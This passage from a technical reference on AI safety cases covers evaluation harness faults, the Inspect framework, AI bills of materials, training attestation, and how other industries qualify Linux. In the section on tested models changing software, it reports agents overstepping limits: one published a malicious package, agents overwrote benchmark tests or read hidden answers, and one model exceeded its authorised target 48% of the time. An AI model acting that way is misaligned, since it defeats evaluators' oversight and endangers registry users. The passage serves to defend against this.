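Most of the faults the audit found overstate what agents can do. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into websites, an overstated score makes the developer more cautious than necessary. An understated score is worse because it makes the developer less cautious than necessary.

When a test understates a model's ability, the cause is often mundane. In the browser section of OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked because the scoring program looked for page elements that the websites had since moved or renamed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the test, by 28 points. That is probably a maximum, because 13 tasks are 28% of the section and the agent would have had to pass all of them to gain 28 points. They also mention that limits on how often agents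 could contact WebArena's websites stopped them from finishing tasks, and that mathematics tests marked right answers wrong when they were not in the expected format.

A single setting can have a greater effect than any of these. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the parameters of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, Qwen had repeated itself on 93% of the problems until it reached the limit on answer length, so its score was close to the share of problems it finished. Someone who reran the test with Qwen's long-form "thinking" mode off, the default, found that the unedited model scored 44% to 52%.

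If the test had been about chemical weapons instead of mathematics, a developer who ran it with thinking mode on would have reported that the model knew almost nothing, while any user who kept the default setting would have had a model about six times as capable. The total of 7.9% doesn't reveal the cause, but a glance at the transcripts would have revealed it, because nearly all of them ended in the middle of a loop.

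Refusal tests have a further weakness, which is that they count harmful answers, so anything that stops the model from answering makes it look safer. A model that returned nothing would get a perfect score, much like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. Take the invented assistant from the start of this reference, which refused 1,996 of 2,000 requests for help with chemical weapons, and suppose that 100 of those refusals were empty replies from an overloaded server. The assistant then refused 1,896 of the 1,900 requests it answered, or 99.8%, which is still above the 99% that the developer claimed. But the server may have failed on the longest and most technical requests, and the developer does not know how the assistant would have answered them. If it would have complied with all 100, its refusal rate is 94.8%, far below the claim. A harness for safety tests should therefore record an empty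 reply as a failed test and try again.

### Inspect

Organisations that test frontier models for dangerous abilities increasingly share software. One of the main frameworks is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released as open source in 2024. METR and Apollo Research, two non-government organisations that evaluate frontier models, have adopted it. Inspect was also among the frameworks Zhu and colleagues surveyed for their checklist, and four of the paper's co-authors work at the institute.

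A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver controls how the model works on them, including the prompt, the tools it may use, and what information it keeps between steps. The scorer judges the result. The dispute over MMLU was mostly about scorers, while the gap on ARC-AGI-3 would come from differences in solvers. A developer can replace one part without changing the others.

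Each run produces a log of every message, tool call and score, along with the settings and the version of Inspect. If a scorer is later found to be faulty, the developer can apply a corrected one to the saved log without running the model again. A faulty solver requires a new run, because the model may have worked without its earlier reasoning or one of its tools, and the developer can't tell from the log what it would have done otherwise.

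Agents being tested often need to run commands, and Inspect can run those commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a Docker container. It also has a "local" option, meant for tests that already run entirely inside another sandbox, which runs the commands on the same machine as the test itself. Used anywhere else, this option could give the agent access to the evaluator's files, so a safety case should state which option the developer used.

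The institute publishes Inspect on PyPI in numbered releases, with a public list of changes, and runs automated tests on the code. Those tests can catch a scorer that crashes or adds up wrongly, but would not catch one that works as its author intended and still measures the wrong thing, as the January 2023 version of lm-eval-harness arguably did. Many benchmarks for Inspect are in a separate collection, Inspect Evals, to which outsiders contribute, so a score depends on the versions of both Inspect and the benchmark's code.

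Inspect is a Python package that usually runs with access keys for the models it tests, so installing it carries the same risks as installing LiteLLM. A malicious release could also quietly alter the scores.

The MMLU episode shows both a benefit and a risk of sharing a harness. Many people were watching the same ranking, users noticed that LLaMA's scores looked wrong, and volunteers rewrote the code for everyone. Until then, the tokenization fault had lowered the score of every model based on LLaMA, and users noticed only because Meta had published its own result from different software. If every laboratory and institute used one harness, a fault in it would lower all their scores alike, and the agreement between them would look like evidence that the scores were correct.

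### When the tested model can change the software

A model under test may be able to affect the libraries and harness that a safety case usually takes as given. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under cybersecurity evaluation had published a malicious package to a public registry. Evaluation harnesses often download packages from such registries at the start of a run, so a model that can publish there could in principle alter the software that will test it next.

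Some benchmarks already have milder versions of this problem. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace files in it without the password, for instance with a test that always passes. Another group found that KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

OpenAI has tested how often its models overstep in this way when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from one developer's test of its own model, so evaluators should still set up their tests for a model that behaves more like GPT-5.6 Sol.

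The agent's machine should hold neither the answers nor the scoring program. The evaluator can copy the agent's results to another machine and score them there. The agent should get packages from a private copy of the registry that it can read but not change, and it should not have access to any password or token that would let it publish anything. Comparing hashes of the harness from before and after the run would show whether the agent had altered it. If the agent did publish something to a public registry, the developer has to treat it as a possible attack on everyone who uses that registry, including the developer's own engineers.

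### What to record so that a score counts as evidence

A percentage score reported on its own provides almost no assurance, because a reader cannot tell which of these faults might have affected it. Five kinds of record would let someone check.

| Record | What it would have settled |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the harness and of the benchmark's code | Which MMLU marking method produced LLaMA-65B's score |
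| Full configuration, including reasoning effort, memory, tools and length limits | Why GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one run and 99.9% in another |
| Raw transcripts of every attempt | That Qwen was looping and never finished |
| Results of known-answer checks | That an agent could pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing |
| A rerun in a second implementation | That LLaMA-65B's 49% came from the software |

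Developers can easily publish the version number and configuration, because a harness like Inspect saves them automatically. Publishing raw transcripts is harder when the test is about weapons, since a transcript may contain dangerous instructions. A developer can keep those transcripts private, publish their hashes, and let an outside evaluator read them under an agreement.

Known-answer checks run the harness on cases where the right score is already known. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that performs each task correctly. If it fails a task, the task or the scoring is broken. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and one that lists every possible answer should do no better than guessing. Other industries ask for similar evidence, called tool qualification, before they rely on a software tool to check a product.

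For a refusal test, the developer can feed the scorer a set of answers that experts have already labelled and count its mistakes. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, m the share of harmful answers that the scorer misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The scorer then reports a rate of

r = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

which gives

h = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

The scorer flagged 4 of the invented assistant's 2,000 answers as harmful, so r is 0.2%. If the scorer misses 30% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the true rate is about 0.29%. It would have to miss 80% of harmful answers for the true rate to reach 1%, the limit for a claim of 99% refusals. A mediocre scorer is therefore good enough for that claim, ignoring chance variation in which requests the testers chose. A claim of 99.75% refusals would fail if the scorer missed 30% of harmful answers.

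To show with 95% confidence that a scorer misses fewer than 5% of harmful answers, the developer needs to test it on 59 labelled harmful answers and find no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The answers must resemble what the model would write, because a scorer that catches 59 plainly written recipes may miss the same information in a short story.

A second implementation guards against mistakes that nobody thought to check for. It helps most if different people wrote it, though both programs may still use the same dataset with the same wrong reference answers. Two programs can reach nearly the same total, as HELM and the original MMLU code did for LLaMA-65B, while disagreeing about many individual answers. The developer should therefore compare the results question by question and give priority to reading the transcripts where the programs disagree.

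Rerunning everything can be expensive. ARC Prize spent between about $26,000 and $50,000 on each standard-harness run of GPT-6 Astra. A developer could instead rerun a random sample of tasks, or have someone else write a second scorer and apply it to the saved transcripts. The second scorer costs little, but it would not have revealed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 run, where the scoring was correct but the harness had deleted the model's reasoning.

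## The G7's bill of materials for AI

A developer can gather evidence only about outside components it knows it has. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of what an inventory of an AI system should contain. The list builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), which governments had promoted for five years.

### From seven fields to seventeen

The US government took up SBOMs after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian intelligence entered federal networks through a tampered update to network-management software. An executive order of May 2021 told the Commerce Department to define the minimum contents of an SBOM, which the department published on 12 July. Of the seven data fields, four identified a component, one gave its relationship to other components, and two recorded who had compiled the list and when. The list had to cover only top-level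 dependencies, which was about the limit of what tools could do at the time.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaced that version on 29 July 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with 17 other agencies from the United States and 13 other countries. It adds ten fields. Seven describe the SBOM itself, including its version, its digital signature and the tool that generated it. The other three give each component's licence, its hash and the algorithm that produced the hash.

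An SBOM should now cover every component, including all transitive dependencies. If an entry is missing, the author should state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it, so that a buyer knows whether the supplier has it and can be pressed for it.

Authors may still leave out files that are not code, such as a tokenizer's vocabulary and, arguably, a checkpoint. CISA added no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 document instead.

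### Using an SBOM when someone announces a flaw

As in the XZ case, a company can search its SBOMs to find which products contain a newly announced flaw, but some of those products may not be at risk. For example, if an assistant includes an image library with a flaw in the code that reads TIFF files but accepts only text, an attacker cannot send it a TIFF file.

The company can tell its customers so in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice that gives a product one of four statuses for a particular flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status comes with a reason, in this case that an attacker cannot reach the faulty code. A VEX statement is a very small safety argument, and it can have defeaters. For example, if the next version of the assistant accepts scanned documents, the statement becomes false even if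 the library hasn't changed.

CISA also wants customers to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the flawed component. That works only if the list is complete. CISA writes that tools have improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data, but tests of the tools suggest otherwise.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) ran three widely used SBOM generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same JavaScript and Rust projects. Their lists of dependencies differed substantially. The differences grew when a project had no lock file, and sometimes the SBOM was empty. None of the three filled in the supplier's name. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found every tool it tested less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences.

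*Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine tools examined the same application and counted between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. It also cites a survey of more than 3,500 Docker images, about half of which contained manually installed packages. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.

A lock file improves an SBOM, according to *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), because it records the exact version of every dependency. A developer that pins its packages to guard against attacks like those on LiteLLM therefore also gets a better SBOM.

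### Seven clusters, fifty fields

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* after about seven months of drafting. Italy and Germany led the work, and the European Commission took part. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency ANSSI, the G7 document is meant to increase transparency and speed up the response to vulnerabilities and breaches. It supplements the ordinary SBOM with 50 fields in seven clusters.

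The metadata cluster has ten fields and is nearly the same as CISA's description of the SBOM itself. The difference that matters for models is in the relationship field, which in the G7 version covers components that are "largely derived" from others as well as those that include others. CISA's definition, published two months later, covers only components that another component needs to operate. A fully fine-tuned model runs without the checkpoint it started from, so that checkpoint would not count as a dependency under CISA's definition.

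Nine fields describe the system as a whole. They cover its producer, version and intended use, and the models, databases and other software in it. They also cover how data moves between the parts, including calls to outside services, and whether the producer uses customers' data to improve the model.

The models cluster is the largest, with 13 fields for each model. They include the name, version, producer, licence, hash, architecture, type of training, and kinds of input and output. A description field covers the model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage.

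The ten dataset fields apply to data from any stage of the model's life, including evaluation. They cover where the data came from, how the producer collected and cleaned it, how sensitive it is, and the hash of the dataset file. For synthetic data, the suggested entry is the method used to create it. The document doesn't mention the model that generated the data or the checkpoint that model started from. A developer would need this information to guard against subliminal learning.

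The last three clusters are short. The infrastructure cluster has one field for the software needed to run the system and one for a link to a hardware inventory. The security cluster has four fields, for protective measures, certifications, the producer's security contact file and a link to known vulnerabilities. The performance cluster has one field for security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation, and one for operational figures, such as uptime and speed.

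### A record for an invented model

Suppose a company called Tern Software sells LeaseReader, an assistant that answers questions about rental contracts. Tern made it by fine-tuning Alder-8B, an open-weight model from Alder Labs. Both companies are invented. Part of Tern's record might look like this, with a last column that is not in the G7 document:

| Cluster | Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
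| Metadata | Author and generation context | Tern Software, after build | Tern's own knowledge |
| Metadata | Dependency relationship | LeaseReader's model derives from Alder-8B | Tern's own knowledge |
| System | Components | Model, clause database, output filter | Tern can check |
| Models | Hash of Alder-8B's weights | SHA-256, 9f2c…71ab | Tern can check |
| Models | Alder-8B's properties | Transformer, 8 billion parameters | Tern can check |
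| Models | Alder-8B's training | Pretraining, then instruction tuning | Copied from Alder Labs |
| Models | Alder-8B's lineage | No earlier model, no distillation | Copied from Alder Labs |
| Datasets | Fine-tuning data | 12,000 annotated leases, with hash | Tern can check |
| Datasets | Provenance of Alder-8B's pretraining data | Public web pages up to June 2025 | Copied from Alder Labs |
| Datasets | Hash of that pretraining data | Unknown | Tern has no access to the data |
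| Infrastructure | Software | Serving engine and driver, with versions | Tern can check |
| Security | Vulnerability referencing | Link to Tern's advisories | Tern's own knowledge |
| Performance | Security metrics | Ignored hidden instructions in 188 of 200 test leases | Tern can rerun the test |

Tern can check the entries it can derive from Alder-8B's file, but it depends almost entirely on Alder Labs for the file's history. It can test some of the copied entries indirectly. If the model accurately describes events from late 2025, the date given for the pretraining data is wrong or incomplete. If it fails on the same unusual tokens as another company's model, Tern has reason to examine the lineage entry more closely. Neither test could confirm that the entries are true.

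A safety case can use the checked entries as evidence about LeaseReader, but it should present the copied ones as statements by Alder Labs, because their accuracy depends on the company's knowledge and honesty. A supplier can also leave out a base model, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2.

### What has no field

LeaseReader's record lists a test score of 188 out of 200 but not the evaluation software that produced it. The G7 document covers the evaluation dataset and security metrics but has no field for the evaluation harness or its version. The choice of harness can change a score substantially, as it did for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, so a reader could not safely compare Tern's score with a competitor's.

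The standard formats allow it to be recorded. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that writes records of evaluation harnesses in CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats. The tool also marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, much like the last column of Tern's table.

The document mentions the tokenizer only as an example under input properties, where it suggests naming "the type of tokenizer". The type would not reveal a change to a single vocabulary entry. The document does not mention chat templates. The model hash may cover the weights, the model file or other related files, so Tern could follow the guidance with a hash that leaves out the tokenizer and template.

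The working group also considered a field for autonomy, meaning how much a system decides for itself, and agreed that it would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do. For example, a poisoned model that can send payments is more dangerous than the same model drafting letters for a person to check. But the group left the field out, noting that countries may address autonomy in other ways, including safety requirements. A safety case would therefore have to describe the system's permissions separately.

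### The four gaps

Even a complete and honest record would not solve four problems that Cesarano and Monperrus identify in the AI supply chain.

*Verifiability* means that anyone can check that a file is what its producer says it is. A model's hash cannot verify how the model was trained. Suppose Alder Labs unknowingly trained its model on text that included 250 poisoned documents, then published the model file and its hash. Tern's download would match the hash, but the match would prove only that Tern has the file Alder Labs published. Tern could not check the training by repeating it, because training never repeats exactly.

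*Versioning* lets a developer record a working combination of parts and return to it later. Ordinary package managers do this for code, but AI systems also have dependencies that nobody declares. LeaseReader finds relevant clauses by using an embedding model to turn each clause into a list of numbers, then searching an index of those numbers. If Tern upgrades the embedding model and keeps the old index, searches will return the wrong clauses without any error message. The G7 record can list the versions of both parts, but it has no field to show that the index works only with the model version that produced it.

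The problem is worse when the model runs on the supplier's servers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not return to the earlier version. They propose a lock file for the whole system, covering models, prompts and indexes as well as code. For a hosted model, the supplier would also have to agree to keep old versions available.

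*Observability* means that operators can detect a change in a system's behaviour and trace it to a cause. Broken software often crashes, but an AI system with a faulty part may keep giving plausible answers. In one of the paper's examples, a company rebuilds its search index, tightens a filter and edits a prompt within two weeks, and the answers get worse. The usual dashboards show only that the system is fast and running. The company could find the cause only if it had labelled every answer with the versions of the parts that produced it. An SBOM for each release lists the versions but doesn't link them to individual answers.

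*Traceability* means being able to list everything an artifact came from and everything made from it. This is hard for merged and distilled models, which have more than one parent. Cesarano and Monperrus also want the record to include decisions, such as the test score a model needed for release, because a different threshold could have changed which checkpoint customers received. Existing inventories mostly describe items one at a time, so nobody could use them to find all the models trained on LAION-5B.

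### Tests of AI inventory generators

Filling in 50 fields by hand for every model would be slow, so several groups have built tools that generate the records. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran one from the security organisation OWASP on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The records averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness on the tool's built-in scoring system, and none scored above 69.

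Every record had all the fields that the file format requires, but only 39% named any datasets, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had a safety assessment. Almost every record had a description, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to assume that a record is complete because it exists.

The generator may have caused some of the gaps. None of the records stated an intended use, although model cards (the descriptions publishers write for their models) often include one. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports a clear error by the same generator, which listed the technical paper for a version of OLMo 2 but reported the model's energy use as missing, even though the paper gave 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining.

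Xu and colleagues followed the references for 26 models that can write code and scored how well the publishers had documented ethical questions such as consent and energy use. The average score rose from 1.77 out of 5 for the model cards alone to 2.82 with the linked documents. But some of those documents described a different model or version, so a generator that follows links needs to check which model and version each document describes.

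A language model can also write the entries. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight small projects and rated 91% of the 124 resulting fields perfect or good. Entries copied directly from training logs were the most reliable, while the language model occasionally invented details. In a safety case, an invented entry is worse than a blank one because nobody will think to look for the correct information.

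*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 98.7% reproducibility for its automated records. The test used a cancer-prediction workflow in a simulated research environment, with a type of model far smaller and simpler than a language model, so the result is little evidence of how the method would work for a frontier system.

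### Signing each step of training

A generator that works from published documents can only repeat what the publisher wrote. Other researchers want to collect signed evidence during training.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains models on its users' behalf. The platform hashes the inputs and outputs, records the settings and signs the result. It detected unauthorised changes to all the files it recorded, and producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Users cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. This would be a serious restriction for a frontier laboratory, which constantly changes its training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform would not detect poisoned data in a valid format.

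*Atlas* (2025) relies on processor features that isolate a program and sign a statement of what ran. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the older language model BERT, it added less than 8% to training time. Its support for the graphics chips that do most of the computation in large-scale training was still incomplete.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most ambitious system with results. At every training step, it records a hash of the training data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update. It signs these records in a chain, so that nobody can edit an earlier one undetected. It also reruns randomly chosen steps from their saved starting points. A single step repeats exactly with the same software and starting point, unlike a full training run.

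The software makes the fingerprint by multiplying each parameter matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with d rows and l columns, where l is much smaller than d, and hashing the result. A change Δ to the parameters goes undetected only if ΔQ = 0. Any l rows of Q are almost certainly linearly independent, so each non-zero row of Δ must have at least l + 1 non-zero entries. With d = 4,096 and l = 41, an attacker would have to change at least 42 parameters in every row they altered, in exactly the right proportions, to keep the fingerprint the same.

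The random reruns catch other kinds of cheating. If the software reruns each step with probability p, the chance that it misses all k dishonest steps is (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, it would miss a single dishonest step 99% of the time, but it would miss all of 250 dishonest steps only about 8% of the time.

Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Kimi K2.5 has about 500 times as many parameters as the model in that run. The practical version also depends on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers. A well-funded laboratory determined to cheat might be able to do either.

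Training Witnesses could narrow the verifiability gap considerably, because a customer could check that a model was trained on the declared data and nothing else. The certificate would still be valid if the declared web crawl contained poisoned pages. But once someone identified those pages, a verifier could check whether they were in the training data, which was impossible for most models built on LAION-5B.

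*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), by contrast, only proposes a design. A checkpoint at the entrance to a company's trusted systems would allow, quarantine or block each model according to signed claims about its data, code, settings and scan results. The paper describes a plan for testing the idea but reports no results.

### Who has to supply the information

The G7 document states that its elements "are not mandatory", and CISA's update creates no new requirements. Tern can ask Alder Labs for the missing entries, but the guidance gives Tern no right to an answer.

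European law goes further for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of such a system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies components for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

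LeaseReader is probably not a high-risk system. If Tern used Alder-8B in a recruitment product, it would need a written agreement with Alder Labs despite the open licence, but not with the volunteers who maintain the tokenizer library. It is unclear how a company is supposed to get such an agreement from a laboratory whose model it downloaded.

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the parameters, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model poses systemic risk. Exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training data. For an ordinary product like LeaseReader, Tern may therefore be entitled to less information about an open model than about a closed one.

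The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM covering at least the top-level dependencies, a standard that CISA has just abandoned as too shallow. They must include the SBOM in technical files that authorities can ask to see, but they need not publish it. Many services that people use only through a website fall outside the law.

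Volunteers who publish code without commercial activity have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use count as "stewards", which must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities but do not face fines. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over the open-source components they use and report any flaws they find to the maintainers. The company selling a product that contains XZ Utils would therefore be responsible for the inventory, rather than XZ's one overworked maintainer.

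### Should inventories be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that the supplier does the work while its customers get most of the benefit. Alder Labs gains little from recording every dataset, but hundreds of companies might need that record if one dataset turned out to be poisoned. The Hugging Face records and the Foundation Model Transparency Index both suggest that voluntary disclosure has not produced this information. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that regulation or contracts will have to make some disclosures compulsory.

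Generating a record takes little work, but checking it and keeping it current takes more. CISA expects a new SBOM for every release and concedes that cloud services change so often that the volume of SBOMs could overwhelm both suppliers and customers. A large AI company has the resources to do this, but small open-source projects would struggle. The Cyber Resilience Act largely solves that problem by placing the duty on the company that sells the product. But the seller cannot record facts that only the original developer knows, so the developer of a pretrained model has to take on some of the duty.

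Secrecy is harder to deal with. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, data licences may forbid disclosure, training methods may be trade secrets, and a company that names its sources may invite lawsuits. A regulator could see the full record in confidence, and customers could get signed answers to specific questions, such as whether a model descends from a particular checkpoint. Customers would still have to trust whoever signs the answers.

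The most serious objection is that compulsory inventories would create false comfort. The Hugging Face records had every required field but almost no useful descriptions, and a legal duty to fill in 50 fields could easily produce more records like them. Similarly, *Mind the Gap* warns that companies will rely on existing generators to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and will have no way of noticing when a generator's omissions put them in breach.

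A shorter compulsory list would be easier to enforce. It could require the hash of every file that shapes the model's input or output, the exact checkpoint the model started from, and the identity of any model that generated its training data. Anyone with the files can check the hashes. The other two entries are harder to verify, but they are specific enough for an investigator to disprove, unlike a paragraph about "responsible data practices".

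## Linux in cars and medical devices: how other industries credit software they did not write

A company that has an inventory of its outside components still has to decide how far to trust them. Makers of cars, medical devices and factory equipment have dealt with that question for decades, and their safety standards contain rules for it. Many engineers want to use Linux, but it is a hard case for those rules because its developers did not write it with the standards in mind.

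### Why Linux does not fit the standards

Safety standards mostly regulate how people develop software. The developer writes down what the program must do, then traces each requirement to the design, the code and a test. The records should show that the program does everything required and nothing else. Makers of safety-critical systems have usually used software written specifically for those systems, according to the British software company Codethink.

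Linux runs most of the web and most smartphones, so it has had far more use than any purpose-made system, but it has no such records. Open-source programmers often reply that the source code is the specification. The software researcher Derek Jones objects in *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (The Shape of Code, 2025) that source code specifies what a program does, which may differ from what it is supposed to do.

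In 2019 the Linux Foundation launched ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) with Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, Linutronix and Toyota (Olin, 2019, *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems*). ELISA has working groups for cars, aircraft and medical devices, and develops shared methods, tools and documents, but it does not produce a safe version of Linux. It warns companies that its output cannot make their systems safe or relieve them of legal liability. One of its goals for 2025 was to add written requirements to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which would begin to fill the gap Jones describes.

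### What Red Hat's certificate covers

In May 2025, Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, announced a safety certificate for its In-Vehicle Operating System. The firm exida had assessed the system against ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. The standard grades safety functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, based on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Red Hat's system can support functions up to ASIL B, such as controlling brake lights.

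The certificate covers much less than Red Hat ships. Safety-critical programs may use only the components Red Hat lists, which are several parts of the kernel (including memory management and process scheduling), a few system services, and a subset of the standard C library. The programs must also run on approved hardware, at first a single Renesas chip, and carmakers must install Red Hat's signed files instead of building the system from source.

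Red Hat did not know which cars would use its system, so exida assessed it as a "safety element out of context", a component built on assumptions about how customers will use it. The supplier lists these assumptions, and each carmaker has to show that they hold in its own vehicle. If an assumption does not hold, the certificate does not support the claims that depend on it.

Red Hat made up for the missing specification by extracting requirements from Linux's manual pages, which describe what each function does, and writing tests. Jones estimated that the full job would take 24,000 test files, not counting tests of combinations. He assumed 2,000 functions and 10,000 options, each with one test of correct use and one of incorrect use. A kernel with most optional features removed would need fewer. When he wrote, tracing the requirements through to the code appeared to be unfinished.

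One of Jones's readers, who was helping to develop a certified product with 10,000 lines of code, called ASIL B Linux "a joke" and asked how anyone could have tested every line. Jones expected competition to improve the quality of such certificates over time. Red Hat also says it developed the approach with exida, which then assessed it. The certificate should therefore carry less weight in a safety case than a review by someone who had no part in designing the method, though the collaboration is not evidence of a fault.

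Codethink has made a narrower claim for its own Linux system, CTRL OS. *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025) lists only four safety features: scheduling critical processes, detecting when one exceeds its time budget, detecting when one misses a deadline, and terminating processes. A separate monitor, written in another programming language, watches the scheduler. Codethink assumes that any software module may be compromised and repeats its tests after every change. Exida accepted the development process in April 2025, with the final safety case still to come.

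The safety engineer Peter Ladkin pointed out in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (Ladkin, 2025) that a company using CTRL OS would have to show an assessor more than 50 documents required by the standard, and he doubted that Codethink had many of them. Codethink's Paul Sherwood disputed this in a reply with the same title (Sherwood, 2025), arguing that "defensible safety" should take precedence over "blind compliance". The standards also offer ways to earn credit other than following them from the start, which weakens Ladkin's objection.

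### Routes to credit in three standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest, and offers three routes for software:

- Compliant development (route 1S) means that the developers followed the standard throughout.
- Proof from use (route 2S) relies on a long record of operation without dangerous failures.
- Assessment of existing software (route 3S) lets a company write the specification and collect the evidence afterwards. It has to test the software against that specification, show that functions it doesn't need cannot interfere, and identify how the software could fail and what the system would do about it.

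BSI's *PD IEC/TS 61508-3-1*, a supplement on reused software, allows proof from use only for functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2. Proof from use also replaces only part of the standard. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* explains that a company still has to calculate the risk of random hardware faults and decide how the system responds when it detects one.

Route 3S suits Linux best, and in principle it would suit a borrowed AI model too. A company could specify and test a narrow function, such as extracting the rent from a lease. But it could not show that the model's other abilities don't interfere with that function, because nobody can separate them from the ability the company needs.

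An assessor's approval doesn't bind a regulator. The 61508 Association's *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), a British guide to such assessments, notes that safety inspectors may still consider other factors.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, uses the term SOUP (software of unknown provenance) for ready-made software not developed for medical devices, and for older software without adequate development records. The manufacturer must identify the exact version. For all but the lowest-risk software, the manufacturer must also specify what it needs the SOUP to do and what hardware and software the SOUP needs to run. It then checks the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could endanger a patient, and repeats the analysis when the SOUP changes.

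For the highest-risk software, the manufacturer must also identify which parts of the system it has to separate to control risk. Suppose an infusion pump uses Linux to draw its screen. If a small separate processor controls the motor and enforces a maximum dose, a frozen screen cannot cause an overdose, and the manufacturer has to prove much less about Linux.

Most of these steps would work for an open-source library used in an AI system. Checking a model checkpoint for known faults is harder, because publishers seldom provide anything like a bug list for a specific checkpoint.

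ISO 26262 also lets a company qualify an existing software component. The company needs a specification, and evidence that the component meets it and suits the intended use. It also needs evidence that the component's developers followed a recognised standard, which is hard to provide for Linux. Red Hat considers ISO 26262 notably weak on complex existing systems, because it was written with simpler control units in mind.

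In a 2021 ELISA Project workshop session, *A Maintainable and Scalable Kernel Qualification Approach for Automotive*, engineers from Red Hat and Intel proposed combining this route with the standard's ordinary rules for software development. ISO/PAS 8926, a supplement on existing software, followed in 2024. Red Hat based its certification on the ordinary rules and aligned it with the supplement.

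### Rating a tool by the harm its errors could do

Carmakers also depend on compilers, test programs and other tools that never go into the car. Under ISO 26262, they assess whether an error in a tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide one, and how likely someone would be to notice the error.

| Could an error cause or hide a fault? | Chance that someone would notice | Confidence needed in the tool |
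|---|---|---|
| No | Does not matter | Level 1, no qualification |
| Yes | High | Level 1, no qualification |
| Yes | Medium | Level 2, qualification |
| Yes | Low | Level 3, strictest qualification |

ISO 26262 rates a tool for a particular use. A compiler can put a fault into a program, but a company that thoroughly tests the compiled program has a good chance of catching it. To qualify a tool, a company can cite experience of using it, assess how its developers work, test the tool itself, or choose one whose developers followed a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions, ISO 26262 favours the last two. Red Hat supplies a qualified compiler with its vehicle system, and in October 2026 it announced that it would work with Ferrous Systems to add safety-qualified tools for Rust (Red Hat, 2026).

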